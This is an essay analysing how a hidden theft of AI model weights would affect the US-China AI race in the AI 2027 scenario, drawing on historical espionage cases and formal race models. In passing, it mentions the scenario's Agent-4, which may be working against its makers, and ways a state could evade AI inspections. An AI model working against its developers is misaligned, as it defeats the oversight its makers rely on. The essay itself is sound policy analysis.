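Washington could treat the spies at OpenBrain the same way, by letting them collect research that leads nowhere. This would work for algorithmic secrets, which China keeps stealing, but it would do little about Agent-2, because DeepCent already has the whole file. Silence would also leave OpenBrain open to further theft, since it could not shut out the spies completely without revealing that it knew about them.

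If OpenBrain hides the theft from its own government, the company could still quietly close its connections, which would prevent a second theft. But the government would go on believing in a six-month lead, and bargaining from that false belief would be risky. It would also be furious with OpenBrain if it found out.

### A vast theft that governments treated as normal

Detecting a theft need not lead to escalation, even when the public hears about it. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that intruders had copied background-check files on 21.5 million people. The files included what applicants for security clearances had written about their finances, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

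James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly called China the leading suspect. He also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that the United States would have done the same given the chance. In September he told a House committee that the breach was intelligence collection and not an attack, because the intruders had stolen data without destroying or changing any. The head of the personnel office resigned. The administration discussed retaliation but never formally accused the Chinese government.

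Later that month, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets online to give its own firms a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. China later said that criminals had stolen the personnel files.

Clapper was applying an old norm. Governments spy on one another, expect to be spied on, and mostly respond by improving their security and expelling or arresting spies. The norm gives a President some reason not to treat the loss of Agent-2 as an act of war, particularly if American agencies are trying to steal Chinese models.

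It is unclear how far the norm would cover a stolen model. Agent-2 is a company's most valuable product, so taking it resembles the commercial theft that the two presidents agreed to stop. It is also a hacking tool that the Defense Department considers a critical advantage, which makes it a target for ordinary espionage. The stolen personnel files helped China identify American spies, but thousands of copies of Agent-2 can themselves do research or look for weaknesses in American networks. The theft of the files is therefore good evidence that a huge theft can pass without a crisis, but weaker evidence that this one would.

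### Why a victim might help to keep the secret

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives a reason for silence other than tricking the thief. In *Secret Wars* (2018), he argues that governments that catch a rival secretly intervening in a war often say nothing because both sides may want to keep the war limited. Publicity makes that harder because it lets hawks at home demand a stronger response. It also makes each side's intentions harder to read, since an open intervention looks like a public commitment that the intervening state will have to defend. A state that hides its part makes it easier for its rival to ignore the intervention, and a rival that then keeps quiet signals that it also wants to limit the war.

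In Carson's best-known example, the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in fighter jets with Chinese or North Korean markings. American listeners heard them speaking Russian on the radio, so the US government knew whom its pilots were fighting. It kept this from the American public for fear that people would demand action against the Soviet Union. The Soviet government, for its part, kept its pilots away from areas where the Americans might capture one.

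In the case of Agent-2, this suggests that a President who wants to avoid a confrontation over Taiwan should keep the theft secret and respond in ways that only Beijing will notice. American officials in *Arms Race* do roughly this, although the export controls that follow are public. Beijing would have its own reason to keep quiet about American sabotage.

Carson's argument applies only when both governments know what has happened. If one of them has missed it, a crisis may be postponed, but the two sides cannot show restraint over the theft or agree on limits. The argument is also about covert military intervention. The Soviet pilots in Korea did not make the Soviet Union steadily stronger while Washington kept quiet, whereas DeepCent's use of Agent-2 would improve China's position every week.

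A leak could undo this restraint. Hundreds of people at OpenBrain and in the government might learn of the theft, and the President would then face the anger that secrecy was supposed to prevent, along with accusations of a cover-up. Secrecy caused similar trouble with the American programme, later known as Venona, to decode Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s. The messages confirmed that many people accused of spying were guilty, but the government would not publish them or use them in court. Benson and Warner (1996) write in *Venona* that this secrecy had "a political and social price". Some Americans suspected that the government was protecting spies, while others thought it was persecuting innocent people. Moscow had learned of the programme from its own agents, so the secrecy kept more from Americans than from the Soviet Union. Truman may never have heard of the programme, and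 he kept dismissing accusations that the messages supported.

### Washington finds out months later

AI 2027 contains an event that could expose the theft months later. In August, wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees catch the last Chinese spy. If Washington still ordered the wiretaps in a version where the theft had gone unnoticed, the spy's confession could lead investigators to the insider whose access the thieves used in February. The President would then learn that China had been running Agent-2 for six months, and would have to ask whether it also had Agent-3. Beijing might not know that the spy had talked.

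The President also has more dangerous options in August. In February the United States responds with cyberattacks and military signalling. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres, as a last resort if the American lead is threatened. About 60 per cent of China's AI computing power is now at one site, up from 40 per cent in February, which makes that site a more tempting target. Officials would learn of the theft just as they were looking for signs that the lead was in danger.

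Discovering the theft late would also damage diplomacy. By August, China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. A government that had just discovered a six-month-old theft would find Chinese promises even harder to believe.

The Fuchs case is an example of late discovery. The American government learned about Soviet atomic spying bit by bit, and different people knew different parts.

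| Date | What came to light | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1943 | An American Communist with Soviet contacts unknowingly reveals the secret bomb project to the FBI | The FBI, which reportedly had not known that the project existed |
| September 1945 | A Soviet defector in Canada reveals that spies have got into the project | The White House, within days |
| July 1946 | An official Canadian report confirms wartime Soviet spying | The public |
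| Late 1946 | A decoded message from 1944 lists scientists working on the bomb | A few army codebreakers |
| September 1949 | Decoded messages point to Fuchs | The FBI, then the British |
| February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs, who has confessed | The public |

Washington therefore knew in general about the theft for more than four years before it learned of the most damaging source. According to the CIA's memorandum, nobody seems to have known in detail what Fuchs had passed on until the British questioned him a few days before his arrest. He confessed, but a year into his prison sentence, Time's *Problem in Security* reported that atomic officials still could not tell how much of his highly technical knowledge had reached Moscow in usable form.

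Fuchs's exposure quickly changed American politics. A week after his arrest, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of Communists in the State Department and began his anti-Communist campaign. In March Truman approved a larger hydrogen bomb programme, partly because Fuchs had attended early discussions of the weapon. Talks on sharing atomic research with Britain collapsed because the spy was a British scientist. In 1951 an American judge sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for their part in atomic espionage and blamed them for the war in Korea. The Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China had also shocked Americans in the months before Fuchs's arrest, so his exposure cannot account for all of this.

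Most of the anger over the theft fell on Americans and their allies. Truman did not retaliate against the Soviet Union, and he had little to gain by it. The Soviets had already built their bomb, and an attack could have started a war without taking away what their scientists had learned. In August 2027, an attack on China's main data centre could still destroy much of the computing power that runs the stolen model, so Truman's restraint in 1950 is only limited reassurance.

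A late discovery could be more dangerous than an early one. The victim may feel it has less time to act, because the thief has used the model for months and may be close to pulling ahead. The victim may also be angrier, because every assurance the thief gave during those months now looks like a lie. Retaliation may achieve less by then, but a frightened or humiliated government might not weigh that calmly.

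The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how much a few days can matter. American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba after Soviet officials had denied placing offensive weapons there. Most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued, and then announced a naval blockade. A President in August 2027 could also keep a discovery secret while advisers argued, but the delay would do more harm. DeepCent's AIs are by then multiplying the speed of its algorithmic research by ten, so in six days it would make two months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace.

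## How a hidden theft changes the race

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months before the theft and by two or three months in the autumn of 2027. If the theft stayed hidden, OpenBrain's lead would shrink in the same way, but OpenBrain would still believe it was about six months ahead.

A lab's belief that it is ahead can rest on weak evidence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI described a conversation in which a security official at a leading lab dismissed worries about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. That doesn't rule out theft, since a thief can keep stolen work hidden.

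Some policy proposals depend on having a lead. Anthropic argues that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. IFP, an American think tank, wants a longer lead so that the United States has more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. But a thief who copies the newest model has it whether they were six months behind or 24, so a single theft can wipe out more when the lead is long.

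### Spending four months on safety

Suppose OpenBrain thinks it is six months ahead, stops improving its models for four months, and spends the time making them safe. The table compares three cases, in months.

| | No theft | Theft discovered | Theft hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed lead at the start | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Real lead at the start | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Time spent on safety | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Believed lead at the end | 2 | 1 | 2 |
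| Real lead at the end | 2 | 1 | −2 |

If OpenBrain knows about the theft, it cuts its pause for safety work to one month. If it doesn't know, DeepCent catches up halfway through the pause and is two months ahead by the end, while OpenBrain still thinks it is in the lead.

This arithmetic is right only if DeepCent covers the same ground as quickly as OpenBrain did. At its August 2027 speed, DeepCent would need two to five months to repeat OpenBrain's last two months of progress, so OpenBrain might still be ahead after a four-month pause. But DeepCent would speed up as its models improved.

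One of the two endings of *AI 2027* includes a slowdown like this, though OpenBrain knows how small its lead is. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, because Agent-4 may be working against its makers. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, with a more transparent model that speeds it up 20-fold, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

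OpenBrain recovers because it gets more computing power. In November, with the gap narrowing, the President shuts down the advanced AI projects of five American competitors and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. The President would have had much less reason to do this then if the lead had still seemed comfortable.

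A developer can allow for a theft it doesn't know about by keeping part of its lead in reserve. Suppose OpenBrain thinks there is a one in four chance that its real lead is two months and a three in four chance that it is six. It could pause for two months without being overtaken in either case. A four-month pause would carry a one in four risk of being overtaken, even though the average lead is five months.

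### A careful victim and a thief in a hurry

OpenBrain could be more careful if it didn't know about the theft. In October, opponents of a slowdown argue that DeepCent is only two months behind and that America would lose its lead. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee agrees and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If its members had believed the lead was six months, two of them might have switched sides, which would have reversed the decision.

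A comfortable lead can also be a reason to keep racing. In November of that same ending, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. If they had believed they were six months ahead, they could have made the same argument with more confidence. So overestimating its lead makes a victim more careful only if it wants to use that lead for safety.

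With no emergency repairs to stop it, DeepCent might also copy every new model. If it took about a month to get each one running well, DeepCent's models would stay about a month behind, however fast OpenBrain's research became. OpenBrain would in effect be developing models for both countries, but it could still run more copies and more experiments because it would have about twice DeepCent's computing power.

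The thief knows that the race is close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits until it has caught up before taking this risk. In a highly hostile race, a capable state may take the risk while it is still behind. Stealing a model makes the thief more capable and may let it catch up, and both changes make it more likely to take the risk.

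The thief could also decide it has time to be careful, since it knows the victim isn't hurrying. It could hold back its best products, which would hide its progress without slowing its research.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that an AI race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about one another.

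Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others do.

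For two teams, when μ is less than *e*, the probability of disaster is:

- 1 − μ/(2e) if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own
- 1 − 2μ/(3(e + 1)) if each team knows only its own capability
- 1 − μ/(3e) if both teams know both capabilities

For larger values of μ, some of these formulas change. The table gives three examples.

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Neither team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
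|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. When both teams know everything, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the other team could gain by cutting its own and winning. Two teams that know they are well matched therefore take almost none. The last row is an exception to the general pattern, because knowing everything is safer there than knowing only one's own capability. Armstrong and colleagues find that this can happen when both enmity and μ are low.

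In all three cases the two teams have the same kind of information. After a hidden theft they would not, because only the thief would know the real gap, but we can use the same rules to work out what happens. Let *e* be 1, and let each month of lead be worth 0.1 of capability.

With a six-month lead and no theft, OpenBrain chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a theft cuts the lead to two months and OpenBrain knows, it lowers its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

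If the theft is hidden, OpenBrain keeps its safety level at 0.6. DeepCent is 0.2 behind in capability, so it can win with any safety level below 0.4. It chooses a level just below 0.4 and wins, with about a 60 per cent chance of disaster. OpenBrain is now certain to lose, but disaster is less likely than when the theft is discovered, because OpenBrain's caution lets DeepCent win while still taking some care.

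The result changes if the theft closes less of the gap. If the real lead is still four months, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent when OpenBrain knows about the theft and about 80 per cent when it doesn't, since DeepCent has to cut its precautions further to win. At three months the two chances are about equal. In this version of the model, a hidden theft is therefore less dangerous than a known one only if it closes more than half the gap. By the figures in *AI 2027*, the theft closes half or two-thirds of it.

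DeepCent also has to know how careful OpenBrain is. A spy could find out, but without one, DeepCent might cut its own precautions further to be sure of winning. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, but a real victim might notice its rival's progress and speed up.

### Learning that a rival is close

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to deploy a dangerous military technology. As in the earlier model, each state gives up some safety to perform better, and a disaster harms them all. States may have no information about capabilities, or the information may be private or public.

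The races also differ in how decisive they are, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that performs 10 per cent better than its rival might have a 52 per cent chance of winning an indecisive race, but a 72 per cent chance of winning a more decisive one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins.

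Revealing a rival's capabilities can lower the risk if the states turn out to be far apart, since they then compete less, but it can raise the risk if they turn out to be close and so have more reason to compete. A theft narrows the gap between two states, so announcing it would probably make the race more dangerous. If the theft stays hidden, only the thief knows how close the race is, and the victim goes on behaving as if it were far ahead.

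A careful victim may still win an indecisive race, and its precautions would then protect everyone. If the race is decisive, the thief is more likely to win by cutting its own precautions, so the risk depends mostly on how far it cuts them.

Neither model fits a hidden theft well. In the private-information model, a state is unsure of its rival's strength but knows it is uncertain and can allow for that, whereas OpenBrain would be confident in a wrong estimate of its rival's strength. Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability independently, but a thief with continuing access gets stronger whenever its victim does.

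### If the leader doesn't know about the copy

An example from an online discussion of model theft shows how knowing about a theft could push the leading company to race. Company X has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs four months to train a better model and another four to train one that is roughly superintelligent. X knows that its rival, Y, has the same weights.

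Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each of the two steps should take it 20 months. But X is unsure of these estimates and fears that Y could reach superintelligence in as little as five months, so it hurries. Without the weights, Y would probably have needed at least another year to build a similar model. X would then have had about 17 months to do eight months' work. It could have spent more than half its computing power on safety and had time to negotiate with Y.

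The five-month figure exaggerates the danger. It is the fast end of the range for a single step, and Y has to complete two.

If X doesn't know that Y has the weights, it will think it has the full 17 months. Suppose this leads it to spend half its computing power on safety, so that it takes 16 months instead of eight. On the central estimate Y needs 40 months, so X still finishes two years ahead.

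The outcome depends on Y's computing power. If Y had half as much as X, the same ratio as DeepCent to OpenBrain, its two steps would take 16 months and the race would be a tie. X would learn how close the race was only near the end, if at all.

Y also learns exactly how good X's model is by stealing it. This could calm Y if it had feared that X was much further ahead. Inspecting another country's nuclear missiles can be reassuring in the same way, but an inspection doesn't give the inspecting country any missiles, while Y can use the stolen model to speed up its research.

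### Deterrence that depends on spying

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI powers can deter one another as nuclear powers do. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable its project, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper's ladder of escalation runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Stealing model weights is on the same rung as covert sabotage.

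Deterrence works only if each state can tell when the other's project has become dangerous. If DeepCent ran a stolen model in secret, American officials would see a project six months behind and have little reason to threaten it. China has spies inside OpenBrain and could still tell when to threaten the Americans, so deterrence would restrain only the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most companies, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on an AI project. That is less convincing for DeepCent at its closed site than for the American companies, whose weak security also makes a theft possible.

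A hidden theft could also make the standoff more stable, at least for a while. The authors think no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A China that had secretly narrowed the gap would have less reason to attack American data centres. The standoff would become dangerous if DeepCent moved ahead, because Washington might threaten DeepCent's project too late for the threat to work.

To improve poor visibility, they propose relying less on spies. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of each other's data centres, similar to the unarmed observation flights allowed under the Open Skies Treaty. AI inspectors might examine a site's code and commands, then report only whether it was complying, without revealing any secrets. They call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

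Such an inspection could find a stolen model if the inspector knew what to look for, such as a mark the developer had hidden in the weights. But the paper suggests that an AI inspector might reveal only whether a site is creating new destabilising models, so a site that only ran a stolen model might pass. China could also move the copy elsewhere before the inspection.

### Counting chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is less exposed to this problem because the inspectors would track chips and wouldn't need to know which country was ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's outline of the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres they inspect. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one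 of the plan's creators, says that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

A stolen model running in an audited data centre would face the same limits as any other model. The risk is that China runs it on the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody found. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert effort on those chips would need more than a decade to set off a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI. In one version of the plan, the covert effort has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million. About half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the covert effort has about one chip for every 200 used openly for research.

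A stolen model could give this effort a head start. If the effort would otherwise take 12 years and the model saved four, it would finish in eight, which is less than the decade or so that the plan needs. These numbers are only an illustration, and a stolen model would help less on so few chips.

Stealing a model would be hard once the deal was in force. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. A theft before the deal is harder to rule out, and it could make China less willing to sign. Part of the deal's appeal to China is that it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie, but it would gain less if a secret theft had already brought it almost level.

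The AI Futures Project replies that a covert effort would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. It puts the chance of both at under 10 per cent in its scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of its blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the deal and cheat even with little chance of winning. This is a good objection if China expects no serious penalty for being caught, but a weaker one if discovery would end the deal and restart a race in which the United States had far more chips.

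Chip counts would also matter less if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew such a method, since each could use it secretly. The plan includes efforts to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so that progress depends mainly on computing power that inspectors can count. But anyone secretly holding a model that was good at AI research could still use it to look for those algorithms.
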